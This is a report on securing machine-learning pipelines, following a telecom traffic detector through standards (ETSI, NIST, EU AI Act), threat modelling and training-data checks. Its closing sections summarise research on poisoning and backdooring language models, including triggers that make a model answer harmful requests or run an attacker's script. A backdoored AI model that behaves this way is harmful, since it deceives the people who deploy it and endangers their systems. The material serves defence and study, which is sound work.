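# Securing machine-learning pipelines across the model lifecycle

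## What a machine-learning pipeline is and where it can be attacked

A machine-learning model is software that gets its behaviour from examples. Developers choose its general mathematical form, and a training program adjusts the numbers in that form, called weights, until the model's outputs fit the examples. A machine-learning pipeline is the automated sequence of steps that turns raw data into a trained, tested and deployed model. It often runs again when enough new data arrives. Its artefacts are the datasets, code, weights, settings and deployment packages that it stores or passes along.

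Like a payroll system, a machine-learning pipeline runs on servers, is protected by passwords, and uses software that somebody else wrote, so much of the work of securing it is similar. But an attacker can also change what a model does without touching the code, by changing the examples it learns from, and can sometimes learn about private data by sending inputs to the finished model and observing its outputs.

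A telecom operator might train a model to flag abnormal traffic, such as the flood of packets in a denial-of-service attack, on its backbone network, the high-capacity routers and links that join its regional networks. An alarm would then trigger an automatic response that blocks or reroutes the suspect traffic. *MLSecOps* (2024), a white paper from the Swedish network-equipment maker Ericsson, outlines this scenario and names poisoned data, evasion and denial of service as the risks to plan for. The automatic response makes both kinds of error more harmful. A missed attack gets through, and a false alarm can lead the operator to cut off its own customers.

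### From DevOps to MLSecOps

The methods for building such a system grew out of ordinary software engineering. Developers used to write a program and hand it to a separate operations team to run. DevOps combined the two jobs and automated the steps between them. Each code change triggers an automatic build and test (continuous integration), and a build that passes moves towards the live system without anyone copying files by hand (continuous delivery). Faster releases left less time for a security review at the end. *Security Risks and Best Practices of MLOps* (Calefato, Lanubile and Quaranta, 2024) describes how this problem led to DevSecOps, which includes security controls from the start and maintains them throughout.

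MLOps, short for machine-learning operations, applies the same automation to models. *Towards Secure MLOps* (2025), a survey of attacks and defences, traces it to 2015. The main complication is that a model can change when its data changes, even if nobody has edited the code. An MLOps team therefore has to keep versions of datasets and weights as well as code, and keep monitoring the model after release. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, adds in its *MLOps Overview* (2025) that teams tend to release a whole new model where software developers would update the old program.

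MLSecOps is MLOps with security controls built into every stage. In 2024, Calefato and colleagues found no accepted definition of the term and only three sources that defined it. Practitioners preferred "MLSecOps", while the one academic paper that Calefato's team found used "SecMLOps" for the same thing. *SecMLOps* (2026) still uses the academic term for its framework, which requires testing every model against hostile inputs before it goes live.

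Ericsson's February 2024 paper sets out the approach for telecom. It presents MLSecOps as a layer on top of existing security, which must already be mature, and makes security the shared responsibility of machine-learning developers, security staff and operations teams. The paper recommends practices but includes no experiments, comparisons of protected and unprotected pipelines, or counts of attacks stopped. It is useful as a record of what a large supplier considers sound practice, but it does not show how well the practices work.

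### One model's life

Ericsson's generalised architecture has two environments, one for experiments and development and one for staging and live operation. They use four stores, which hold data, source code, models, and metadata (the records of what each run used and produced). Artefacts move between the stores and the processes, and each process has its own security controls. The operator's traffic model would pass through the architecture roughly as follows, though job titles vary between companies.

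The pipeline begins with routers, which export flow records, short summaries of which addresses exchanged how much data and when. In the data-engineering stage, engineers remove duplicates and broken entries from these raw records, and analysts mark past attacks to produce a dataset. The privacy and compliance teams get involved here because a record of who contacted whom can be personal data. Ericsson adds that in anomaly detection, a strange entry may be a genuine event or the product of a malicious attack, and only someone who knows the network can judge which.

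Data scientists run the experiment, starting from the dataset and sometimes from the weights of an existing model. They test which features of the traffic to use and which algorithm to train, then hand over code and one or more candidate models. Machine-learning engineers rebuild this work as a training pipeline that can produce the model again automatically and an inference pipeline that feeds live data to it. The operations team packages both pipelines and installs them in the live environment. Mistakes can easily happen in this handover because, as the Cloud Security Alliance notes, data scientists are often inexperienced at building production software. As a safeguard, Ericsson uses a signed reference model from the experiment. Given the same inputs, the automated pipeline should produce a model that behaves much like the reference.

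Once installed, the training pipeline takes in raw data and produces a trained model and logs of the run. The next stage, testing, takes in the trained model and a holdout set (data kept back from training) and produces a set of scores and a decision. *Landseer* (2026) treats the holdout set as the basis of this stage. For the backbone, the most important scores are the share of known attacks the model catches and the number of false alarms it raises in a day. Data scientists compute the scores, and security engineers add their own assessment. *Towards Secure MLOps* describes the decision as a gate that combines automatic evaluation with manual review.

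At release, the operations team replaces the old model with the approved version from the model registry, which stores each version with its records and approval status. The deployed model reads live flow records through the inference pipeline, sends alarms to the system that blocks or reroutes traffic, and produces serving logs. A platform team keeps the servers running.

Operations and security staff monitor those logs for errors, odd inputs and drift, which is a change over time in the data a model receives or in the relation between that data and the right answer. For example, a popular new video service can change the pattern of evening traffic and cause more false alarms. Monitoring then produces a feedback message that restarts the training pipeline on fresh records. Because this continuous retraining uses recent traffic as training data, anybody who can send packets across the backbone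 has some small influence on the next model.

Ericsson covers the end of the lifecycle in only a line or two, listing retention rules for stored data, secure disposal once the retention period ends, and deletion of unneeded artefacts. The operator should apply these measures to old datasets, logs and model weights, since weights can reveal information about the records used to train them. The Cloud Security Alliance lists among departing customers' concerns that a supplier cleans up their data and that its models do not retain it.

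### What attackers want and what they can reach

An attacker may want to tamper with the model so that it misbehaves, steal the model or the data behind it, disrupt the service, or evade the model once without changing it. These aims overlap. A gang that plans to flood the operator's network might first steal a copy of the detector to practise against. An attacker can also disrupt the service without taking down a server. ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems), a public catalogue of attacks that the American non-profit MITRE maintains, has an entry for chaff data, which are inputs that set off so many detections that analysts waste their time on them. If detections trigger an automatic response, chaff could also get innocent traffic blocked.

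What an attacker can do depends on their access. An outsider can supply data without an account, and for the backbone model this is anyone whose device sends traffic that the routers record. A user can send inputs to the finished model and see its answers. Hardly anyone queries a backbone detector directly, but a patient attacker can query it slowly and indirectly by sending odd traffic and noting whether it gets through. An insider, or a thief with an insider's credentials, can read and perhaps rewrite datasets, code and weights. *Towards Secure MLOps* cites research by IBM's X-Force team in which valid credentials on widely used commercial platforms were enough to poison training data and steal models. A supplier provides a dataset, a library or a ready-made model, which the operator's own staff then bring into the pipeline.

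What an attacker can do depends on their knowledge of the system as well as their access to it. The survey uses the common terms for levels of knowledge: a black-box attacker sees only the model's inputs and outputs, a white-box attacker has the weights, training data and settings, and a grey-box attacker has something in between, such as leaked documentation.

Five attacks on data and models recur throughout the literature:

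- Data poisoning means changing or adding training data so that the resulting model misbehaves. Against anomaly detectors, MITRE D3FEND's *Poison AI/ML Training for Evasion* describes the obvious goal, a model that has learned to treat the attacker's behaviour as normal.
- A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a chosen trigger. A backdoored traffic model might catch every flood except those with one peculiar pattern of packet sizes, and it would pass ordinary tests because the test data does not contain that pattern.
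- Evasion leaves the model alone and changes the input, so that the finished model puts something malicious in the wrong class. A data thief could spread a large transfer over several weeks so that no single hour looks unusual.
- In model extraction, the attacker sends a model many queries, records the answers and trains a second model to imitate them. The copy saves the cost of building one, and it gives the attacker a private place to rehearse evasion.
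- Membership inference is an attempt to find out whether a particular record was in the training data, for instance from the confidence of the model's scores. For a model trained on flow records, success could reveal that a certain customer's connections were among them.

### Old security problems and new ones

Calefato and colleagues collected the known risks of MLOps and advice for dealing with them. They searched Google Scholar for academic papers and Google for other sources, then kept the 13 of 60 promising results that gave usable advice. Twelve of these were web articles and one was an academic paper. From them they drew 15 risks and 27 practices, under eight themes.

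Most of the risks are ones that any company faces, such as insiders abusing their access, outsiders breaking in, unpatched libraries, and staff who lack training. The standard remedies also apply, such as isolated networks and least privilege, which means giving each account only the access its job requires. Companies have to extend these remedies to training datasets and model weights, which are new targets for the same attacks.

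A smaller group of risks is specific to machine learning. Calefato and colleagues place data poisoning, adversarial inputs and model inversion (the reconstruction of training data from a model's outputs) in this group. They list encryption of training data among the remedies for these risks, but it seems to me only a partial one.

Encryption helps protect the data store from intruders, but it doesn't stop a customer from sending poisoned traffic, which the routers routinely record. A firewall doesn't stop this either, because the network exists to carry customer traffic.

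The review rests on limited evidence. It records what people recommend but doesn't test whether the recommendations work. Two pairs among the twelve web articles have nearly the same title, so some of the agreement between the articles may be repetition. Calefato and colleagues took the small number of sources they found as a sign that knowledge of the subject was at an early stage.

### Which attacks have happened

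*Towards Secure MLOps* matches attack techniques from the ATLAS catalogue with documented cases and groups them into design and setup, model development, and operations. Its summary table covers 29 techniques and marks those that are traditional attacks on computer systems. All six techniques in design and setup are traditional, including phishing and the abuse of valid accounts, compared with none of the nine in model development and two of the fourteen in operations. This fits Calefato and colleagues' finding that attackers get in by the usual routes but can do new things to data and models.

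The survey gives an example case for all but three of the techniques. Some of these cases are crimes. Fraudsters beat the identity checks of the American company ID.me and claimed government benefits. A malicious package that posed as a component of PyTorch, a popular machine-learning library, reached users through routine updates and sent their access keys to the attackers. In the ShadowRay campaign, intruders took over training platforms that accepted commands without a password. Other cases are the work of researchers. The security firm Skylight worked out how to get malware past the antivirus product Cylance. The survey's example of a backdoor is PoisonGPT, a language model that its makers altered, as a demonstration, to give false answers on chosen topics.

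Since September 2025, MITRE has given each technique in its ATLAS catalogue one of three grades, according to MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025). "Feasible" means that the technique has worked in a research setting. "Demonstrated" means that it has worked in a red-team exercise (a mock attack by hired or in-house testers) or on a realistic system. "Realized" means that an attacker has used it in a real incident. The grades below come from version 5.1.0 of the catalogue, from late 2025.

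| Attack | Where it strikes the traffic model | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Abuse of valid accounts | Any stage | Realized |
| Poisoned training data | Data collection, retraining | Realized |
| Evasion | Serving | Realized |
| Poisoned model weights | Training, model registry | Demonstrated |
| Use of a backdoor trigger | Serving | Demonstrated |
| Denial of service | Serving | Demonstrated |
| Chaff data | Serving | Feasible |
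| Model extraction | Serving | Feasible |
| Membership inference | Serving | Feasible |

A grade of "realized" means that somebody has documented an incident, not that the attack is common. A low grade is weak evidence of safety, since membership inference can look like ordinary use and a victim may never notice it. The grades also change. By May 2026, PromptRiskDB, an independent site that republishes ATLAS data, listed model extraction as realized and membership inference as still feasible. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 new case studies from one project, and a switch to monthly releases, so a survey built on the catalogue will soon be out of date. Some of the additions concern language models and AI agents, and these matter less to an operator with a traffic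 classifier.

No case in the survey's table comes from a telecom operator's network. The closest is probably the one involving VirusTotal, a service where anyone can upload suspicious files and security software makers can learn from them. The survey reports that a campaign of borderline malware samples there changed how several commercial detectors classified files, and that new malware eventually got past them. Like the model on the backbone, those detectors were learning from data that strangers could send.

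## Security baselines and risk assessment

Ericsson's design stage starts with a security baseline, the minimum set of controls that every system must have before anyone considers its particular risks. In the risk assessment, the team then ranks the threats to one system to decide which extra controls are worth their cost.

A security baseline can come before the risk assessment because it requires no estimates about the particular system. Every pipeline needs individual accounts, backups and a list of its artefacts, whatever it predicts. People assessing risks can overlook a threat or rate it too low, and such a mistake does less damage when the baseline is in place. The baseline also makes risks easier to estimate. For example, the chance that an intruder rewrites the training data depends on whether the whole data team shares one password. Without a baseline, an assessment would mostly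 list faults of this kind, which have the same remedy in every system.

But this model learns from traffic that strangers send, and no general list of controls will account for that. A joint paper led by France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, recommends a dedicated risk analysis whenever an organisation deploys an AI system.

### The European baseline

In December 2025, ETSI, a standards body that the EU officially recognises, published *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223). Wired-Gov, a British public-sector news service, traces the baseline to the UK government's voluntary code of practice on AI cybersecurity and to guidelines from the British and American cybersecurity agencies.

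In April 2025, ETSI published the text as a technical specification, TS 104 223, and described it as 13 core principles that expand into 72 trackable ones (ETSI, 2025). It then went through a three-month approval procedure to become a European Standard. The scope, phases and 13 principles stayed the same. The April specification listed outside documents such as ISO/IEC 27001, the international standard for managing information security, as necessary for applying it. The December version makes them optional reading, which makes conformity easier.

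The 72 provisions fall into five phases. "Shall" marks a requirement, which a company must meet to claim conformity, and "should" marks a recommendation. Of the provisions, 49 contain at least one "shall" and 23 contain only "should", and the two kinds are spread unevenly across the phases.

| Phase | Principle | Provisions | With a "shall" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 1. Awareness of AI threats | 5 | 4 |
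| Design | 2. Design for security | 9 | 8 |
| Design | 3. Threat evaluation and risk management | 7 | 5 |
| Design | 4. Human responsibility | 5 | 1 |
| Development | 5. Tracking and protecting assets | 7 | 6 |
| Development | 6. Secure infrastructure | 6 | 5 |
| Development | 7. Secure supply chain | 6 | 6 |
| Development | 8. Records of data, models and prompts | 6 | 3 |
| Development | 9. Testing and evaluation | 6 | 2 |
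| Deployment | 10. Communication with users | 5 | 4 |
| Maintenance | 11. Updates and patches | 4 | 2 |
| Maintenance | 12. Monitoring | 4 | 1 |
| End of life | 13. Disposal of data and models | 2 | 2 |

ETSI requires developers to create dedicated environments for building and tuning models, with technical controls that keep these environments separate and limit each account's access. It allows training data that did not come from public sources only in these environments.

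The rules on recovery are looser. Developers and operators "shall" write, test and maintain a recovery plan, and operators "shall" adapt their disaster plans to attacks on AI. But the ability to restore a known good state, meaning an earlier version of the data, model and settings that the operator trusts, is only recommended ("should"). An operator could therefore conform with a plan that only switches the traffic model off, or retrains it on records that still contain poisoned data.

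ETSI also recommends ("should") new security tests after a major update. It requires ("shall") developers to test every model they release to operators or users, but whether each retrained version counts as a release is debatable, especially where one company both builds and runs the model. The SecMLOps framework is stricter and requires such tests for every model. ETSI does require developers, operators and data custodians to repeat their data checks when continuous learning changes a model.

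The only mandatory monitoring requirement (a "shall") is to keep logs. Analysing them is only recommended, so an operator can conform without anyone reading them. A company whose detector retrains on customer traffic has good reason to make all of these recommendations mandatory in its own policy.

### Who has to do what

ETSI assigns most duties to three roles. Developers create or adapt a model. System operators deploy it in their own infrastructure or maintain it. Data custodians control data permissions and look after the data's integrity. One company can hold several roles, and an operator that trains a traffic model on its own flow records holds all three. If it buys the model instead, the supplier is the developer, and the operator is also a developer if it adapts the model.

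Developers must publish cryptographic hashes of any model components they pass on, record where public training data came from, and provide security updates where possible. System operators must test the system before deployment, keep logs, and justify in writing their use of any poorly documented model. Custodians must make sure that the system's use suits the sensitivity of the data, and they take part when a company transfers or deletes data or models. Developers and operators share the duty to analyse threats, and developers must tell operators about any threat they find but cannot fix.

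The standard does not give cloud providers a separate role. A provider that deploys models for customers under contract would count as a system operator, but one that only rents out machines probably would not. ETSI recommends but does not require that developers and operators sign cloud contracts that support compliance. Ericsson goes a little further. It treats security as a shared obligation when a product runs on somebody else's cloud, and includes the provider's controls in the regular risk assessment. A separate ETSI specification, TS 104 033, covers the platforms on which models train and run, according to CADE's *ETSI publishes security standard for AI computing platforms*.

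For the backbone model, a sensible contract would make the provider responsible for the physical machines and for isolating its customers from one another, and leave the operator responsible for its own accounts, data and models. If a badly set permission exposes the flow records, the operator can't assume the provider will notice.

The ETSI standard does not cover systems that academics build and test purely for research and will never deploy. It does apply when a data scientist at the operator tries out candidate detectors, from the first experiment, because those detectors may go live. The excluded projects still carry some risk, because a university team can hold real flow records, and a prototype that nobody meant to deploy can prove useful enough to deploy.

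### Help with applying the standard

For each provision of the April version, ETSI's *Guide to Cyber Security for AI Models and Systems* (TR 104 128, 2025) describes the threat, suggests measures and applies them to four scenarios. Three involve language models. In the fourth, which is fairly close to the traffic model, a software company further trains an openly available classifier to detect payment fraud. The guide suggests training this company's staff on poisoning, evasion, model extraction and attacks through suppliers.

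According to the guide, "regularly" in the provisions means anything from continuously or daily where risk is high to once a year where it is low. Companies may use solutions other than those in the examples. The guide does not cover how to verify that a company conforms.

ETSI lists a separate document, TS 104 216, as guidance on evaluating systems against the requirements in EN 304 223. Wired-Gov reported that this guidance was still in development when ETSI announced EN 304 223 in January 2026.

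### American guidance and European law

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, with baselines. It is now writing overlays that adapt those baselines to particular uses of AI. NIST (2026), an outline of the overlay for predictive models, follows the same order as Ericsson and assumes that an organisation already has the baseline for moderate-impact systems. It details eleven example controls. Five belong to that baseline, and NIST adds advice on applying them to AI, such as giving training pipelines and inference services their own accounts. The other six are additions to the baseline, including threat modelling by the developer and protection against leaks of training data through the finished model.

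NIST planned to publish a full draft by the third quarter of its 2026 fiscal year, which ended in June. On 20 October 2026 the project page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, still listed nothing newer than the January outline. (The odd title follows an executive order of September 2026 that told US agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".)

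The second NIST project applies its Cybersecurity Framework, a general guide to managing cyber risk, to AI. NIST (2025) announced a preliminary draft in December 2025 and held three working sessions on it the following spring. In autumn 2026, NIST's *Cyber SI Profile* still listed the project's status as reviewing comments. The profile will cover the security of AI systems, attacks that use AI and defences that use AI. The traffic model falls under the first and last of these. Telecom companies are not required to follow any of this guidance, and NIST invites organisations to use "as many – or as few" of the overlays' suggestions as suit them.

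The EU AI Act is binding law, but its cybersecurity duties cover only some systems. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of cybersecurity, including, where appropriate, measures against data poisoning, evasion and attacks on confidentiality. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models must also protect those models and the infrastructure they run on.

The high-risk rules are not yet in force. They start on 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists and on 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. A 2026 amendment postponed these dates, partly because the technical standards were late. The European Commission had requested the standards in May 2023, and the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 only one standard,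 on quality management, had been published. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Raposo (2026) considers the amendment's changes mostly cosmetic and thinks that the EU has merely given itself more time.

The missing standards matter because a company that follows them is presumed to comply with the corresponding parts of the Act. ETSI's EN 304 223 does not give that benefit. Its Estonian catalogue entry lists no related directive or regulation.

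It is doubtful whether Article 15 would cover the backbone model. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes safety components of critical digital infrastructure, but recital 55 of the 2024 text excludes components that serve only cybersecurity. A detector that only looks for attacks would probably not count as high-risk, but one that also reroutes traffic after equipment faults might. Either way, the operator has general network-security duties under other EU law, such as the NIS2 Directive.

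EN 304 223 is voluntary, but in practice it binds a company that has promised a customer to follow it. Industry specifications, such as O-RAN's mandatory controls for open radio networks, can have a similar effect.

### A threat assessment for the traffic model

With the baseline in place, the operator can assess the risks that remain. Ericsson suggests STRIDE, a method from Microsoft whose name lists six kinds of threat:

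- spoofing, or posing as another person or device
- tampering, or changing something without permission
- repudiation, or denying an action that no record can prove
- information disclosure
- denial of service
- elevation of privilege, or gaining rights that an account should not have

The team draws the path data takes through the pipeline and checks each store, process and connection for all six types of threat. It then rates each threat it finds and chooses controls for those it will not accept.

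The table below rates one threat of each kind. Likelihood is high if the attacker needs no account, medium if they need a stolen or insider account, and low if they also need access to the internal network that manages the routers. Likelihood drops one grade if ATLAS lists the technique only as feasible. Impact is high if the threat could let attacks go unnoticed, interrupt customers' service or leak personal data, and medium if it would mainly hinder a later investigation. The ratings are illustrative, and a real team would adjust them to fit its own incident records.

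| Threat | Affected artefact | Likelihood | Impact | Chosen control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing: a device poses as a router and sends false flow records | Raw flow records | Low | High | A certificate for each router, which the collecting server checks |
| Tampering: an outsider sends traffic that teaches the model to accept an attack | Training dataset | High | High | Review of new records before training; comparison of each new model with the last approved one |
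| Repudiation: an engineer denies having approved a bad model | Model registry | Medium | Medium | Personal accounts; an approval log that nobody can edit |
| Information disclosure: an intruder copies records of who contacted whom | Training dataset | Medium | High | Records kept in the development environment, with access by role |
| Denial of service: chaff traffic sets off automatic blocks on innocent customers | Deployed model | Medium | High | A limit on automatic blocks, beyond which an analyst decides |
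| Elevation of privilege: an intruder uses the training pipeline's account to release a model | Deployment package | Medium | High | Separate accounts for training and release; a second person approves |

Tampering comes first because it is the only threat with two high ratings. The baseline already provides much of the protection against disclosure and elevation of privilege, since ETSI requires separate environments and limited access. The assessment adds most for the two threats that an outsider can carry out just by sending traffic. Against tampering, ETSI requires checks on the data but at most recommends comparing the new model's behaviour with the old one's. ETSI has no provision on limiting automatic blocks, and the closest it comes is recommending that designers allow for human oversight.

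The controls reduce these risks but do not remove them, since an analyst can still let a planted record through. ETSI warns that AI systems keep a higher level of risk even after controls are applied. It lets system operators weigh the cost of a control against the risk they are willing to bear, so someone at the operator has to decide how much poisoning risk is acceptable and take responsibility for that decision.

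STRIDE can also miss attacks that are particular to machine learning. For example, evasion through a slow data transfer fits none of the six STRIDE categories neatly, because the thief uses a valid customer account, the flow records are accurate, and nobody has exceeded their permissions. Teams therefore do well to go through ATLAS too. ETSI recommends that teams cover AI-specific attacks in their threat modelling and review it regularly, and requires them to repeat it when a new setting or configuration option brings security risks.

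### Checklists and audits

One objection to baselines is that they turn into checklists. A team under pressure could meet a good part of EN 304 223 with paperwork: a training course, an inventory, a recovery plan and a published policy for reporting vulnerabilities. Each is useful, but the team could have all of them and still run a detector that has learned to ignore an attack. Retraining makes the problem worse because the model may change soon after it passes an audit. ETSI (2026) concedes that one-off audits are no longer enough for systems that keep changing, and announces another specification, TS 104 008, which sets out automated, continuing assessment.

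The usual reply is that testable provisions at least allow an audit. The AI Standards Hub, a British information service, expects the standard to give companies a common reference for purchasing and to make audit evidence easier to produce. This argument is convincing for some provisions. An auditor can search the live servers for training data, recompute a model's hash and compare it with the published value, or ask for last month's logs.

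Other provisions are much harder to test. Developers and operators "shall" design systems to withstand adversarial attacks, but the standard does not specify which attacks or how many, so two honest auditors could disagree about the same traffic model. I think the reply succeeds for access, records and software supply, but largely fails for the model's behaviour, where the operator has to set its own thresholds. For example, the operator could require every new version to detect at least as many known floods as the last one, with no more false alarms.

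There is little evidence yet on adoption. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish ETSI's standard and withdraw any that conflict with it. The Estonian edition became valid on 31 December 2025, and the Slovenian edition followed on 6 January 2026. These dates show that the text is available in those countries, but not that companies use it. ETSI's January announcement (2026) names no company that conforms, and there seem to be no published figures on compliance or on whether companies that follow the standard suffer fewer attacks.

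## Collecting, checking and protecting training data

Tampering with the training dataset ranked highest in the operator's threat assessment, and the main defence is to check new records before training on them. Suppose the operator receives ten million flow records from its own routers and a public collection of labelled denial-of-service attacks, which the data team wants because floods are rare on its own network. The routers probably recorded their traffic accurately, but strangers sent it. In the public collection, strangers also chose the records and the labels.

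*AI Data Security* (2025) contains much of the official advice on handling training data. The US National Security Agency wrote it with two other American agencies and the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, New Zealand and the UK. It lists ten practices, from choosing sources to wiping old drives.

### Authority and sources

Some checks come before anyone opens a file. Ericsson requires legal and contractual authority for processing sensitive data. Permission to keep flow records for billing, for example, does not necessarily cover training a model on them, and this problem is much easier to fix before training than after. Ericsson also wants a manager's approval before a team acquires data from an untrusted source, and a second approval, after validation, before the data enters the pipeline.

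Approving a source keeps out unknown publishers, but a source can change after approval. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) demonstrated this for ten popular image datasets. Each dataset was a list of web addresses with captions or names, and each user downloaded the images separately. If a domain lapsed, anyone could buy it and put new images at the old addresses. The paper calls this split-view poisoning, because the person who compiled the list and the person who later downloads from it get different content. For $60, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images. For $1,000, an attacker could have controlled between 0.02% and 0.79% of each of the ten datasets, with older datasets generally more exposed.

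Frontrunning is an attack that works on sites anyone can edit. Wikipedia's editors usually undo vandalism within minutes, but its official snapshots copy the articles in a predictable order. An attacker who edits a page just before it is copied gets the false text into the snapshot, where it stays after editors repair the live page. The NSA cites an estimate that attackers could poison up to 6.5% of Wikipedia this way.

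In 2023, Carlini's team knew of no real attack on a web-scale dataset. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) considers it confirmed that attackers are poisoning training data, though its guidance names no victim.

The remedy for split-view poisoning is a digest, a short value that a cryptographic hash function computes from a file and that changes if the file changes. The publisher lists a digest for every item, and the user discards any download that doesn't match. Six of the ten datasets adopted such checks after Carlini and colleagues warned their maintainers. The checks also reject harmless changes, such as a resized image. The Australian Cyber Security Centre points out that a digest only shows that a file matches what the source published, so if someone poisoned the collection of floods before its release, every digest will still match. A site can counter frontrunning by randomising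 the order of its snapshots or holding back new edits until someone has reviewed them.

The operator should record where and when it obtained the public collection. Developers usually discover poisoned data after training, if at all, which is why ETSI requires them to document the origin of public training data. The standard recommends recording at least the web address and the date and time of collection. The time matters because the same address may have supplied clean data in March and poisoned data in June. If somebody reports an attack, a team with both details can check whether it has the poisoned version. For its own records, the operator should note which router exported them and when.

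### Quarantine and routine checks

Both deliveries first go to an isolated machine. The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends this for all outside data, with automated scans for malicious content and poisoning before anything moves to internal systems. This recommendation was added to the guidance in March 2026, when agencies from seven other countries co-signed it, according to MLex's *Seven national cybersecurity agencies revise Australian AI supply-chain risk guidelines* (2026). Isolation contains a file that carries malware or exploits a bug in the program that reads it, but it doesn't protect against a well-formed file with misleading contents.

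Format and range checks come next, and they can be quite strict for flow records. Each record must list a known router, fall within the batch's time window and end no earlier than it began. Port numbers must be between 0 and 65,535. An IPv4 packet has a header of at least 20 bytes, so a record of 1,000 packets and 5,000 bytes is impossible if the router's byte count includes headers. These checks catch broken exports, crude forgeries and changes of unit, such as when a software update makes a router report kilobytes instead of bytes.

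The NSA also recommends removing duplicates and near-duplicates, which can make a model give too much weight to repeated examples. The operator has to be careful not to merge separate connections that look alike. One connection may cross four routers and produce four records, three of which are redundant. But a flood consists largely of near-identical connections, and merging them would erase the repetition that makes it a flood.

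None of these checks stops poison that consists of real traffic, because its records have valid formats, plausible values and a trusted source.

### Outliers and expert review

The NSA recommends using anomaly detection to find suspicious records that pass the routine checks. This method looks for records that differ statistically from the rest so that the team can remove them before training. It is sensible where most unusual records are mistakes, but works less well for data that will train an anomaly detector.

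Suppose the check flags the strangest 0.1% of the batch, or 10,000 records. Some come from a faulty router card resending packets, some from a real attack, and some from a bank that copies its archives to another city once a quarter. A few may be poisoned. If the team deletes them all, the model loses its examples of real attacks and will probably raise a false alarm at the bank's next transfer. If the team keeps them all as normal traffic, the model learns to accept the attack and any poisoned records.

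The method is also somewhat circular, because an outlier check is itself an anomaly detector. If it could reliably separate attacks from harmless oddities, the operator could run it on the backbone instead of training a model. An attacker may also evade the check by sending traffic that is only slightly unusual, or by sending enough unusual traffic that it no longer looks rare.

A person should review the flagged records, as Ericsson advises for anomaly detection. Because 10,000 records are too many to read one by one, an analyst can group them by source, destination and pattern into perhaps a few dozen incidents. The analyst then compares each incident with maintenance logs, fault reports and the records of neighbouring routers. A forged record often appears at only one router when the connection should have crossed two. The analyst labels the incident as an attack, accepts it as normal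 or excludes it from the training data, and writes down the reason.

Intent is harder to establish than authenticity, since traffic sent to mislead the model will still appear at every router on its path. To make this kind of poisoning harder, the operator could adapt the NSA's advice on web data, which is to trust an image-caption pair only if it appears on many different websites. The operator would accept a new traffic pattern as normal only when many unrelated customers produce it, although a criminal with thousands of hijacked home devices could still satisfy that rule.

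### How little poison can be enough

No review will catch everything, so it matters how much poisoned data it takes to compromise a model. Researchers used to express this amount as a percentage of the training data, which suggested that bigger datasets were safer. Souly, Rando and colleagues tested this on language models in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). The team came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

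They trained models of four sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (weights), using about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) of text per parameter. For the two smaller sizes, they also tried half and double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset at random positions and repeated every combination three times, for 72 models in all.

Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then 400 to 900 random tokens. The backdoor worked if a model generated normal text until the trigger appeared and gibberish afterwards. Souly's team measured this with perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict, and counted a rise of more than 50 after the trigger as a success.

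The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this made almost no difference to the attack.

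Souly and colleagues found much the same when they fine-tuned finished models (trained them further on a smaller dataset). They taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an openly available model, to answer harmful requests only when a trigger was present. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect.

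This casts doubt on the NSA's advice, published five months earlier, to add enough clean data to outnumber the poisoned examples so that the model "forgets" them. The NSA limits this advice to cases with few poisoned examples, but 250 documents among billions of tokens seem to qualify. Clean data may help more if the model is trained on it after the poisoning. When Souly's team continued training a poisoned model on clean text alone, a backdoor that switched its language from English to German slowly weakened.

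The study has important limits. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and a backdoor more useful to an attacker may need more poisoned examples. The largest model was small by commercial standards. Souly's team did not test whether the backdoors would survive the further training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. They also put the poisoned examples directly into the datasets, which an outsider can't do.

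In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how much poisoned text would get from public comment sections into a training dataset. They simulated the attack on stored web pages to avoid harming real sites. About 3.4% of the pages had comments, text extraction preserved 71.9% of the planted ones, and 5.5% of those passed the usual quality filters. Together, these rates give each page about a 0.13% chance of yielding a poisoned document. An attacker who wanted 250 poisoned documents would therefore have to try roughly 190,000 pages, which is feasible with automated commenting.

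Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tried to implant a more dangerous behaviour, in which a model that operates a computer downloads and runs an attacker's script whenever it encounters a trigger. They poisoned 0.1% of the initial training data, then trained the models on clean data in three further stages. The largest model, with 4 billion parameters, issued the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of the test prompts when the trigger was a certain kind of file path. It performed about as well as an unpoisoned model on ordinary tasks.

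That took roughly half a million poisoned documents. A single training run with 2,500 poisoned documents and a different trigger, a rare string of characters, produced the command on only 1.4% of prompts. So the near-constant number of poisoned documents in the 2025 study probably depends a lot on what the attacker wants the model to do.

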